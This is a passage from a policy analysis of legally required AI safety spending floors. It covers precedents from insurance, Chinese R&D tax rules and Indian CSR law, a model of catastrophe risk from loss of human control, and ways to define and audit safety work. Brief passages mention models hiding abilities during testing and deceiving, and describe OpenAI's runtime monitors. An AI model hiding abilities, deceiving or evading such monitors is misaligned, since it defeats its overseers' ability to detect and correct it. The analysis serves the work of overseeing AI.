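Cicala and colleagues found that claims costs rose by 7 percent in the individual market and 2 percent in the group market. These increases almost exactly matched how far insurers had been below the threshold. Premiums did not change, though insurers paid customers more than $1 billion in refunds in the rule's first year.

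Customers may still have benefited. Marone told the American Economic Association that, in all likelihood, part of the increase in claims came from lower out-of-pocket costs for patients. Another part may have gone to hospitals and doctors as higher prices for the same treatment. The ratio counts both the same way, so a regulator looking only at it could not tell whether patients were getting more care or insurers were paying more for the same care.

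### China's research thresholds

China's InnoCom programme gives a lower corporate income tax rate to firms whose research and development spending reaches a set share of their sales. The threshold is 3 percent for the largest firms, 4 percent for medium-sized ones and higher for small ones. In an interview with Impactful Research (2021), the economist Daniel Yi Xu said his study of the programme began when two colleagues showed him that manufacturers' research spending clustered at the percentages where firms qualified for the tax cut.

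Economists call it bunching when many more firms than expected sit exactly at a threshold and fewer than expected sit just below it. To see why this happens, suppose a firm with sales of 1,000 million yuan must spend 3 percent of that, or 30 million, on research to have its tax rate cut from 25 to 15 percent. It currently spends 25 million and makes a profit of 100 million.

If the firm leaves its research spending unchanged, it keeps 75 million yuan after tax. If it spends another 5 million on research, its profit before tax falls to 95 million, but its tax rate also falls, so it keeps 80.75 million. Spending more than 30 million on research would not lower the rate further, so the firm stops at 30 million. A similar firm that spends only 10 million on research would need to spend another 20 million to qualify. It would then keep 68 million, less than the 75 million it keeps now, so it doesn't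 raise its spending.

If firms differ only in their research spending, and the research earns them nothing extra, those up to about 1.2 percentage points below the threshold will raise their spending to reach it. This produces a spike at 3 percent and a gap just below. Economists can estimate how many firms moved by comparing the actual distribution with the smooth one they would expect without the tax cut.

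However, a spike in reported research does not prove that firms did more research. The firm in the example could relabel 5 million yuan of its existing management costs as research. It would then qualify without spending anything extra and keep 85 million yuan, more than if it had done the research.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used tax records and a model of firms' choices to separate real research from relabelled costs. They estimate that 24.2 percent of the research spending firms reported was relabelled, some of it from administrative spending. An earlier version of the paper estimates that relabelling accounted for 30 percent of the increase in reported research, so about 70 percent of the increase was real.

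Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling a firm's genuine research would raise its productivity by 9 percent. They conclude that the programme was justified if other firms also benefited modestly. A rule can therefore be worth having even if it leads to a good deal of false reporting.

Chen and colleagues also find that thresholds work better than tax credits where relabelling is common. One likely reason is that a credit pays for every yuan a firm relabels, whereas a firm that has met a threshold has no reason to relabel more. This counts against the 25 percent tax credit for AI safety research that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, at least if auditors cannot reliably tell safety work from other research.

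### What carries over to AI companies

The risk of a floor becoming a ceiling is probably greater in AI, because there are so few companies that cuts by one could cancel the increases at all the others. Suppose three developers have equal budgets and spend 2, 3 and 10 percent on safety. If a 5 percent floor brings all three to exactly 5 percent, the total does not change. Spending was concentrated even among the 55 Indian firms, where the ten high spenders had spent more before the law than the other 45 combined.

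A floor of 5 percent of research compute would be just below the 6 percent that Anthropic reported for one week in July. If a company spends more partly to be known as the careful one, a floor would make that reputation harder to earn. Publishing every company's share might help, but Indian companies also had to disclose their spending, and many of the generous ones still cut theirs.

Relabelling is also a risk for AI safety mandates, and China's figures are more likely to understate it than overstate it. Chinese firms passed off management costs as research even though the two are fairly different, and safety research is much harder to tell apart from capability research. Suppose a developer raises its reported safety share from 6 to 10 percent to meet a floor. If 30 percent of the increase is relabelling, as in China, the true share rises to only 8.8 percent.

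The insurance case is less applicable to AI. US insurers could tolerate higher claims because the rule limited how much of each premium they could keep. A spending floor for AI would not limit profits this way, so a developer would have no similar reason to let its real costs rise. But it would have a reason to make its safety work look expensive, for example by charging the safety team the full market price for chips that would otherwise have sat idle overnight. Counting chip-hours instead of dollars would remove the inflated price, though the developer could still meet its quota with hours that nobody else wanted.

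India's first year also suggests that companies may struggle to increase this kind of spending quickly. Of 53 large firms with usable data, only about a third reached 2 percent. Many of the others said the requirement was new and they had not had time to find worthy causes. A safety team that suddenly received thousands of chips could also struggle to find good uses for them, which is a reason to raise a required minimum in steps.

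The methods of these studies can't be applied to frontier AI developers. Bunching shows up only when there are enough firms to form a distribution, and five or six developers are far too few. A regulator would have to examine each company's records from before and after a floor took effect to learn whether it had raised safety spending. This is practical with so few companies. In India, where the duty applied to more than 27,000 companies in 2023-24, no regulator could study every set of accounts closely.

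India's formula would also work badly for companies that grow as fast as AI developers. A developer that made a loss in each of the previous three years would owe nothing under a rule based on profits. A rule based on past research budgets would lag behind current spending. Suppose a developer's research budget triples every year, from $1 billion to $3 billion, $9 billion and then $27 billion. A floor of 5 percent of the previous three years' average would require about $217 million in the fourth year, or only 0.8 percent of that year's budget.

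## Setting the size of a spending duty

A spending floor has a unit, a base and a percentage. The unit is what the company must supply: dollars, staff or compute. The base is the total the percentage applies to, such as revenue, the research budget or all compute. Changing the base can alter the obligation as much as changing the percentage, though most proposals lead with the percentage.

### Dollars, staff or compute

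A spending duty set in dollars can cover everything that safety work needs, including salaries, compute and grants to outside researchers. But the price of compute varies. Anthropic told investors that $5 billion of computing capacity it secured through short-term commitments cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year agreements, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). A developer therefore has another way to inflate its safety spending, which is to charge its most expensive compute to the safety team.

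Staff are easy to count, but headcount doesn't show whether researchers have the chips to run large experiments. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, wrote on resigning in 2024 that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", as Haykel notes in *AI Security Tax Incentives*. Headcount will also become a less useful measure of safety effort as AI systems do more of the research.

A compute floor gives the safety team the resource that the rest of the company most wants. It needs a common measure, because a new chip can do far more computation in an hour than an old one. The research group Epoch AI converts different chips into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100, and a regulator could do the same. A compute floor would not help with work that depends mainly on people, such as asking biologists whether a model's advice would help someone make a weapon. The company also has to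 use the compute as it becomes available, because idle chip hours can't be saved for next year the way unspent money can.

### One developer, several bases

Anthropic's accounts show how much the base matters. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) puts the company's 2025 revenue at $4.59 billion, and a news report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts its compute spending that year at $7.3 billion. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.3 billion, spent $8.95 billion on compute and made an operating loss of $693 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Gan calculates from the filing that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025, compared with 27 percent in early 2026.

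| Base for a 5 percent floor | Amount due for 2025 | Amount due for the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $230 million | $815 million |
| All compute | $365 million | $448 million |
| Compute not used for paying customers | At least $226 million | At least $327 million |
| Operating profit | Nothing | Nothing |

In 2025, a spending floor based on revenue would have required less of Anthropic than one based on all compute spending. In the first half of 2026, it would have required almost twice as much as the compute-based floor, because Anthropic's revenue had grown about fourteenfold in a year while its compute spending had grown less than fourfold. Neither figure measures how much more dangerous the company's models had become.

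The choice of year matters even more. A duty to spend 5 percent of the previous year's revenue would have required $230 million from Anthropic for all of 2026, compared with $1.66 billion for the first nine months alone if the duty were based on current revenue. A staff floor of 5 percent would have meant about 265 of the roughly 5,300 people the company employed in September.

Revenue is the easiest base to check because companies already audit it. But a start-up with a powerful model and no sales would have to spend nothing on safety, and Google would have to spend more because of its search advertising unless the law separated out its AI business. Research budget is a more meaningful base because it compares safety work directly with the work that creates new risks, but a company could shrink it by describing some research as product development.

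Total compute is probably the best base for a first attempt. Anthropic told investors that it plans and assesses its compute as a total rather than by individual workload, so it already knows the total better than any part. The main disadvantage is that a company with more customers would owe more safety research even if its models were no more dangerous.

A fifth possible base is a company's own past spending, which is used in the tax credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation. This may suit a voluntary subsidy, but a mandate on this base would set the highest requirements for companies that had already spent the most on safety.

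### A fifth, a third and a quarter

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI announced a new team that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to devote 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over those four years.

The words "to date" made the promise much smaller than it sounded, because they tied it to the compute OpenAI had already secured while the company kept growing. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI. Suppose OpenAI was already using all the compute it had secured, tripled its total every year, and gave safety a fifth of the original amount each year. Safety's share would fall from 20 percent in the first year to 7, 2 and then 0.7 percent in the next three. Over the four years, safety would get 2 percent of all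 the compute the company used.

The promise could also be read as larger, if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, or smaller, if the company meant a single fifth spread over four years. Haykel describes the promise as 20 percent of the company's "compute budget", which would be a far bigger commitment in a company growing this fast.

The team never got the compute OpenAI had promised, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Fortune (2024). Less than a year after the announcement, OpenAI had disbanded the team and both its leaders had resigned. But OpenAI had written that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company toward the promise. Outsiders had no figures to check. A legal spending duty would have to specify the base used to calculate the amount, the period it covers and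 whose work counts.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. Their main reasons were that only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety, that building bigger models would not by itself solve safety problems, and that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early.

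Bengio and colleagues chose one-third to express the view that safety deserves funding comparable to capabilities, and did not calculate it from the cost of a research programme. They defined safety work broadly, including methods to reduce bias and defences against misuse as well as research on controlling AI. They appealed for this level of spending but did not include it among the regulations they proposed.

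A third of Anthropic's research spending would still be a large sum. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the company spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.9 billion on staff and all other costs except serving customers. A third would be about $1.4 billion if only the compute counted as research, and $2.3 billion if the staff and other costs all counted too.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project gave an example in which developers would use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish. At most 5 percent would be left for making models more capable. The group's main aim is to slow development, and the 70 percent would let companies keep earning money while they did less research. To stop developers from getting around these limits, the group would forbid them to train on customer data or buy AI-generated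 data from outside. Otherwise a developer could rent its chips to a friendly company, have it produce training data, and then buy that data.

The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent. The group chose this figure because it would do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capability research. Regulators would adjust the rules until the funded work seemed to improve safety without advancing capabilities too much, and then raise the minimum to around 25 percent.

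Requiring a developer to devote a quarter of all its compute to safety is much stricter than requiring a third of its research budget. In the AI Futures Project's example, customers get 70 percent of compute and safety gets 25 of the remaining 30 percentage points, or 83 percent of research compute. If a developer uses 55 percent of its compute for research, a third of that is 18 percent of its total. Anthropic reported that safety used about 6 percent of its research compute in its sample week in July. To match the example, it would have to raise that share to 83 percent and also raise the share of all its compute that serves paying customers from at most 27 percent to 70 percent.

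### How much safety a service budget buys

None of these percentages comes from weighing the benefits of safety work against its costs. Gan attempts this for one imaginary developer in a model published in November 2026. The model covers the period from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed this period lasts 18 months, during which the developer's compute doubles every six months. The developer uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

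The risk in any month is

risk = (*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of having models at the current level in use, and *k* is the danger of each further step in capability. Both depend on how capable the models already are. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces all later risk. With 5 percent of compute, a month of safety research cuts later risk by about 8 percent. More compute speeds up the learning, with diminishing returns:

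speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Half of the developer's learning comes from studying models it has already released, which takes no dedicated compute. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent therefore makes learning only about a fifth faster.

The regulator in the model seeks the lowest possible risk within two limits. Development can reach each level of capability at most 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake. Customers can lose only a set amount of service, which Gan calls the service budget. In his main case, the budget is 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

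Customers lose their least valuable uses first, so the loss is smaller than the cut in their compute. If only their compute changes, the fraction of service they lose is

1 − √(customer share ÷ 45%)

If this is to stay at 11.5 percent, their share can fall from 45 to 35.2 percent. Moving those 9.8 points to safety raises its share to 14.8 percent and reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent.

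The 14.8 percent therefore comes from how much service the regulator lets customers lose and doesn't take the danger of AI into account. The table shows the results of larger budgets if capability research stays at 50 percent. The last column gives the best result Gan found when the developer can change the safety share during the period.

| Service customers lose | Constant safety share | Risk with that share | Risk with the best timing |
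|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 75% | |
| 11.5% | 14.8% | 57.7% | 51.0% |
| 34.5% | 30.7% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| 69.1% | 45.7% | 31.2% | 30.0% |

Gan does not argue that any of these budgets is the right one. A government would have to decide how much service to give up for each reduction in risk, and the reductions become more expensive as the safety share grows.

Safety work is more useful early because the knowledge it produces reduces all the risk that follows. Early work also takes less away from customers, since the developer has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with. In the best plan for the 11.5 percent budget, safety starts with more than a third of all compute and falls back to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. A much simpler plan does nearly as well. If safety gets 25.8 percent of compute for the first 30 percent of the progress and 5 percent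 after that, the risk is 52.1 percent. A law could plausibly include one change in the required share, but twelve changes would be hard to write and harder to enforce.

### Whether customers or capability research should pay

The extra safety compute could also come from capability research. In Gan's main case, taking a point of compute from research reduces total risk by 25 percent more than taking it from customers, because slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous level arrives. Slower progress also prolongs exposure to the risks of existing models, but this effect is smaller.

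A spending duty causes delay because research speed depends on the square root of the compute devoted to it. Halving research compute cuts the speed to 71 percent of its original level, and the 18 months become about 22. The AI Futures Project's minimums would cut research compute much more. The group assumes that capability gains from published safety work would be worth another 5 percent of compute, which makes the effective research share 10 percent. Gan's formula would then stretch the 18 months to about 28.

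Delay hurts customers because they get better models later and may also have to wait longer for more compute. When the period ends, the developer no longer needs chips for capability research and can use them to serve customers if there is enough demand. If customers can use the freed chips at once, finishing a month earlier is worth a lot to them, so taking the safety compute from customers during the period does less harm than slowing everything down. If the chips would sit idle, delay does much less harm, and some of the safety compute should come from capability research too.

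In the main case, customers are a cheaper source than capability research if they can use more than a threshold of 63.5 percent of all compute once the period ends, and a more expensive one if they can use less. Gan changes one assumption at a time to test how far this threshold moves.

| Assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Main case | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute instead of 50% | 97.4% |
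| Capability research starts with 35% | 46.6% |
| Three quarters of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, instead of half | 75.2% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of their service instead of 11.5% | 106.5% |
| The full-speed period lasts 9 months | 60.6% |
| The full-speed period lasts 36 months | 60.9% |

When the threshold is above 100 percent, taking compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, however many chips customers can use. This happens with large service budgets because customers have so little compute left that losing more would hurt them badly. A high research share has a similar effect because a developer with a lot of research compute can lose a point of it with little delay.

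The threshold depends most on how much customers value extra compute. Gan assumes that the value of service rises with the square root of its quantity. If it rises with the fourth root, so that extra service is worth less, the threshold increases to 240 percent. He describes this as a choice about how to value services, not an estimate.

The model suggests that Anthropic's safety compute should come from capability research. This holds when research takes more than 64 percent of compute spending, however much compute customers can use. In early 2026, at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending went to something other than paying customers. But that figure includes free users and Anthropic's own use of Claude, so the research share could be below 64 percent. The equivalent figure for 2025 was at least 62 percent, which is below that threshold. A law that permanently fixed the source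 of the compute could therefore be wrong within a year.

### What survives other assumptions

Gan assumed the risk figures rather than estimating them from data. He took both the 75 percent and the 40 percent for the risk under regulation from the AI Futures Project's hypothetical assessors. He treats the lower figure as the result of an initial 12-month pause and uses it to work out the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured.

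If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the constant safety share lowers it to 16.3 percent and the best timing lowers it to 13.8 percent. If it is 5 percent, the results are 3.1 and 2.6 percent. The threshold for who should pay stays at 63.5 percent in both cases. If the full-speed risk is 75 percent but the 12-month pause would lower it only to 50 percent, which implies that safety research is less productive, the constant share lowers the risk to 62.9 percent and the best timing lowers it to 58.1 percent.

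Early spending beats a constant share under every version of the risk assumptions that Gan tests, by 0.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The threshold also changes little, staying between 61.8 and 65.3 percent. The conclusion about who should pay is less certain, because plausible research shares and valuations of service can reverse it.

Gan also asks how much a regulator loses by fixing the percentage before anyone knows how safety research will turn out. He compares 13 possible outcomes. At the 11.5 percent budget, in the ten outcomes where safety work does not make models more capable, a constant share chosen in advance leaves the risk within 0.15 points of the risk under the best constant share he tested. This makes sense because the regulator would spend the whole service budget on safety in any case.

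Not knowing the capability spillover, meaning how much safety work also makes models more capable, causes a larger error of up to 5.9 points. With spillover, customers get better models sooner, which makes up for some of the service they lose. A regulator who had known this could have required more safety compute without leaving customers worse off. So finding out how much safety work advances capabilities would be more useful than further refining estimates of its productivity.

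The model has one developer, which always complies, and a regulator who can see how the developer uses every chip. The model represents competition only through the 12-month limit on delay. Real developers would resist the rule and react to each other, so the results are more useful for choosing a policy's direction than for setting the number in a statute.

### Whether safety research can absorb the money

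A large floor could require a developer to spend more on safety than there is useful research to fund. Even at a constant percentage, the required amount grows as fast as the developer's total spending. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (2026), compute spending is increasing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A 5 percent floor would therefore make Anthropic roughly quadruple its safety compute every year, and few research teams can hire and train people that fast.

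At 25 percent, the problem becomes severe. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a 25 percent duty would come to about $10 billion a year. If the company had 500 safety researchers, each would have to find a good use for $20 million of compute annually. Some would run larger experiments than they needed, and managers would be tempted to relabel other work as safety research to fill the quota.

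Some safety work can use a great deal of compute, though. The AI Futures Project gives the examples of large experiments and better monitoring of AI systems while they run. Monitoring AI agents takes more chips as the number of agents grows, even if the number of researchers stays the same. AI systems can also do some of the research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026. If AI comes to lead a similar share of safety research, a shortage of researchers will matter less, though people would still have to choose the research questions and decide whether to trust the results.

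Gan's results give some idea of the stakes if safety research proves disappointing. If the underlying dangers stay the same but all safety research is a quarter as productive, the full-speed risk rises to 97.9 percent, because the ordinary 5 percent safety share achieves less too. Raising that share to about 14.5 percent then lowers the risk only to 96.8 percent, though customers give up as much service as before.

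Slowing capability research can help if safety researchers lack good uses for extra compute, because it gives them more time to think and learn from existing models. In Gan's model, weaker returns to safety compute raise the threshold from 63.5 to 95 percent, which favours taking compute from capability research. But when the overall productivity of safety research falls below about 16 percent of its level in the main case, taking compute from capability research reduces risk by less than taking it from customers, because the extra months mostly add exposure to models that nobody has learned to control.

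Raising the floor in steps, as the AI Futures Project would do, eases the shortage. It can be reconciled with Gan's finding that safety should get its largest share at the start if the steps come before the dangerous period. Gan counts from the point when AI can fully automate coding, so a government could begin at 5 percent now and aim to reach 15 or 25 percent by then. If it began only then, the floor would still be low in the months when safety research does the most good.

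## Defining safety work and auditing the accounts

A company that must devote 25 percent of its compute to safety will want "safety" to cover as much as possible. The regulator needs a definition that lets the company classify many thousands of computing jobs and lets an auditor check those classifications afterwards. Capability spillover makes this hard, because much of the work that makes models safer also makes them more capable.

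### Purpose, content and effect

A purpose test classifies work by why the company did it. It suits research that began with a particular danger, such as an experiment on whether a model hides its abilities during testing. But a company can honestly give a safety purpose for almost anything. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's plan to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and gives as one reason that automated research could help make AI systems do what people intend. A purpose test could therefore count one of the industry's most ambitious capability projects as safety work. It could also exclude useful work that began for commercial reasons, such as a tool for tracing an agent's mistakes that also catches sabotage.

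A content test checks the work against a list of topics. The tax credit that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes uses a list of eight research areas. A list is easy to apply, but a single topic can include very different work. Research on giving models better feedback might teach a model to refuse to help with a cyberattack or to write better code. Lists also go out of date, and a company with a promising new idea would get no credit for it until the regulator added the topic.

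An effect test classifies work by whether it made models more capable. Dean and Larsen use a strict version in their plan for logging and publishing compute use, counting compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This would stop a company from charging a training run to its safety budget because the run also made the model more polite. But the effect on capabilities may appear only months later, when another team finds a use for the result. The test also excludes safety methods that make models more useful, which companies are the most eager to adopt. And it would count useless work as safety work, such as a job that only multiplies random numbers, because that work has no effect on capabilities.

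### Five hard cases

The three tests give different answers for several common kinds of work.

| Work | Purpose: did the company do it to reduce severe risks? | Content: would it be on a list of safety topics? | Effect: does it leave capability unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | Partly | Probably | No |
| Interpretability | Usually | Yes | Sometimes |
| Security of model weights | Partly | Depends on the list | Yes |
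| Monitoring of deployed models | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |
| Evaluations that also measure product quality | Partly | Yes | Depends on how the company uses the results |

Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer, because a user can tell it not to delete any files and expect it to obey. The training also makes the model a much better product, so a company would do nearly all of it without a mandate. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, suggest a narrower category: work that a developer does only to reduce risks to society and that doesn't improve capabilities. One of their examples is training a model to refuse criminal requests. A regulator could count that training as safety spending and exclude other instruction-following training.

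Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to find out why it behaves as it does. They might learn to recognise the internal signs of deception, which is clearly safety work, but they might also discover which training examples taught the model algebra, and the company could then collect similar examples to build a better model. Often nobody knows which kind of result a project will produce until it's over. A regulator could count interpretability as safety work at first and withdraw the credit if the company used the results to improve capabilities within, say, a year.

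**Security of model weights.** The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. The AI Futures Project thinks US companies are far from able to keep out hackers working for a foreign state, so better security would reduce the danger. But the weights are also among a company's most valuable trade secrets, and it would spend a good deal to protect them even without a mandate. Security uses little compute, so it would count for little under a compute floor. Under a floor in dollars, a company might try to count the cost of its whole IT security department. A separate security standard, with no credit for security towards the floor, would be simpler.

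**Monitoring.** Watching models while they run can take a lot of compute. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI introduced in August. Cheap detectors scan the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to increasingly powerful AI agents. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20 percent is relative to the compute that runs the monitored models, not to OpenAI's total compute or budget, although the rest of its headline says that AI companies are spending 20 percent of their resources this way.

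Monitoring could still satisfy a 5 percent floor without any safety experiments. If a company used 30 percent of its compute to run monitored models, and monitoring added 20 percent overhead, the monitors would use another 6 percent. Dean and Larsen's disclosure format avoids this problem by listing misuse monitors separately from research. A law could likewise make monitoring a separate requirement and reserve the floor for research.

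**Shared evaluations.** A test of how long an AI agent can work on a software project without help shows whether it might be able to act against its developer, but it also helps the company sell the agent to programmers. A regulator could count as safety work only the tests the company would not have run for the product, such as tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Evaluations can also turn into capability research if the company trains its next model on the results. Dean and Larsen's logs would record whether a model's output feeds into training, so an auditor could check what the company did with the results without guessing its intentions.

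A regulator could build a definition from these decisions. A computing job would count as safety research if it met three conditions. The company would have to write down, before the job ran, which severe risk it addressed and how. The work would have to fall under a topic on a published list, and the company could not use the results to make models more capable at other things. The company would report monitoring, security and product tests on separate lines of its accounts.

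*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes three criteria for such a definition, though it uses them for a cap on capability research, not a safety floor. Under these criteria, restricting the work defined as capability research should slow AI progress considerably, the definition should hold when companies reframe their work to get around it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on which side of the line a piece of work falls. Counting everything an AI company does as capability research would meet all three criteria, but it would leave the company no room to move compute into safety.

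The definition above is probably weakest on agreement between experts, who could argue at length about whether a result made a model more capable. Westover and Sheffield would settle doubtful cases by calling them capability research. This also makes sense for a floor, because counting capability research as safety work would let a company meet its quota with work it would have done anyway. However, some good research, such as a method that makes models both more honest and better at science, would earn no credit, and a company short of compute might cancel it in favour of less useful work that counts.

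They also think it matters little how a company labels jobs that use hardly any compute. That is true of a compute floor, but under a floor set in staff or dollars, the company would have to classify those jobs too, because a researcher who needs only a laptop still draws a salary.

### What developers disclose now

Anthropic's estimate that safety took 6 percent of its AI research compute depends on what it counted as safety work. The estimate covers 13 to 20 July 2026 and includes alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Anthropic left out work that served safety and capability equally, which suggests that it counted work mainly about safety in full, even if that work also had some benefit for capability. Dean and Larsen's rule would exclude such work and give a lower figure for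 the same week.

A single week is also a short sample. Infobae reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training a very large model. If a big training run fell in that week, safety's share of compute would have been unusually low even if the safety team did as much work as usual. Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down, and it plans to let outside evaluators check them.

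The company also published a figure of 12 percent, but news outlets disagree about what it measures. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, Infobae and Business Today describe it as safety's share of the compute used for research that AI itself carried out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven work of every kind, which would not measure safety work. The first reading is more likely, since three outlets agree on it. If it's right, AI-driven research used at most half of the research compute, because 12 percent of anything more than half would exceed the 6 percent that safety received overall.

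Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6 and 12 percent of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. This combines shares of two different totals into one range. It also replaces research compute with computing resources in general, and safety work with monitoring, which is only one kind of safety work. Safety work used 6 percent of research compute, or about 4 percent of all compute, so a reader who took 12 percent as its share of all compute would overestimate it about threefold.

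Dean and Larsen's example of a disclosure shows how easily a company could choose a flattering figure. Their imaginary company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, 4 percent for safety research with little effect on capability, and 4 percent for monitors that look for misuse. The rest serves customers or sits idle. The company could truthfully report that safety gets 4 percent of all its compute, 6 percent of its research compute, or 8 percent of all its compute if monitoring counts as safety. A law should therefore define which work counts as safety and which total the percentage is based on, and require companies to publish the chip-hours behind each percentage.

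Outsiders have few other sources of information on safety spending. Epoch AI breaks down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research compute, other compute, staff and other costs, but it does not list safety separately.

Publications offer another, imperfect way to estimate the share. An independent analysis used an AI model to sort the titles of 378 blog posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind into safety, capabilities and other work. Safety's share of publications appeared to be rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. But the analysis missed many posts that Anthropic had published only on a separate alignment site, and Google DeepMind's total included much scientific work unrelated to chatbots.

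Even a complete list of publications would be misleading, because developers keep most of their research on improving frontier models secret. Suppose a company runs 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects. If it publishes all the safety projects but only 10 of the capability projects, half of its publications will be about safety. Counting publications also gives the same weight to an afternoon's experiment and one that used thousands of chips for a month.

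### Publishing the work instead of classifying it

The AI Futures Project would avoid most of the work of classifying research by making companies publish whatever they do with their safety compute, so that competitors would share any capability gains. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than deciding whether it was really about safety.

By default, the company would publish all the code and results. It could withhold some code, such as code that would reveal the design of its models, if the auditors approved this in advance. Safety researchers who wanted to keep more secret could appeal to the auditors case by case. The auditors would see the complete records and would have instructions to make sure that the company published any progress on capabilities.

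The main drawback of requiring publication is that safety research could become less realistic. A company would not want to use its most advanced training code in an experiment if it had to publish that code afterwards. Its safety team might then study an older or simpler model, and a method that catches deception in that model might fail on the one the company actually uses. Allowing more secrecy would make the experiments more relevant but would also make it easier to hide capability research among them. The AI Futures Project is unsure how much secrecy to allow.

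Some safety work is also dangerous to publish. For example, a list of the questions that get a model to explain how to make a pathogen would help people who want to make one. The appeals process could grant exemptions, but it might become slow if a large share of the work needed them.

The rule does not remove the need for judgement, either. Improvements in model design could be very valuable, and the exceptions would protect them more often than anything else. Auditors have to recognise these improvements to make sure that companies publish them, so they must still tell capability research from safety research in the cases where the most money is at stake. Publication also doesn't stop useless work, though outside researchers would at least be able to see that it was useless.

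The AI Futures Project considers another approach about as good. Companies would keep their safety research private, while auditors verified that it was safety research and estimated how much each company would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. The regulator would then adjust the floor according to those gains. This would let safety teams work with the company's real models, but the auditors would have to measure capability spillover.

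One way to do that is to estimate how much capability research would have produced the same gain. Suppose a safety team spends 1 million chip-hours on interpretability and finds a better way to filter training data. If the capability team would have needed 200,000 chip-hours to find the same method, the spillover is 20 percent. In its projections, the AI Futures Project treats a 25 percent safety share as worth another 5 percent of capability research, which implies the same rate.

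A regulator could reduce the credit by the same proportion, so that the million chip-hours counted as 800,000. This would be fairer than Dean and Larsen's rule, which would give the project no credit. But the estimate of 200,000 hours is a guess about research that never happened, and the company knows far more about it than the auditor. The regulator could instead set a fixed rate for each kind of research and revise it every year as evidence came in. Fixed rates would be cruder but harder for companies to dispute.

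### Keeping the accounts

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for counting the cost and compute of developing a model. They wrote the principles for laws that apply only to models above a certain size, where a developer benefits from making its total look small. A developer under a spending floor also wants a small total, because its safety work then makes up a larger share of it. The right-hand column of the table adapts the principles to a floor.

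| Principle | Use under a safety spending floor |
|---|---|
| Count everything the developer spends on a project | Failed runs, data generation and abandoned versions stay in the total |
| Leave out open resources that the developer got free from others | Free downloads add nothing to the total, unless the developer itself released them recently |
| Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | The same strict test decides which work counts towards the floor |
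| Allow reasonable estimates | A developer can estimate the compute behind another company's model that it pays to use |
| Require itemised reports | The developer justifies each estimate and each claim of safety work, and an auditor can check them |
| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | The developer has to meet one minimum in dollars and another in compute |
| Update the rules regularly | The regulator reviews the definition of safety work once or twice a year |

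The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 shows why the total has to include all development costs. Its developer reported direct development costs of less than $6 million, but that figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model whose output was part of V3's training. If R1 had cost $20 million, a 5 percent floor would have required about $1.3 million of safety work based on the whole project, but less than $300,000 based on the reported figure.

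Setting separate minimums for dollars and compute makes each harder to game. Casper and colleagues point out that human-written data is expensive but uses no compute, while model-generated data is cheap but uses a lot. Safety work varies in a similar way, so if the law counted only compute, a developer could run enormous automated tests and hire nobody to study the results.

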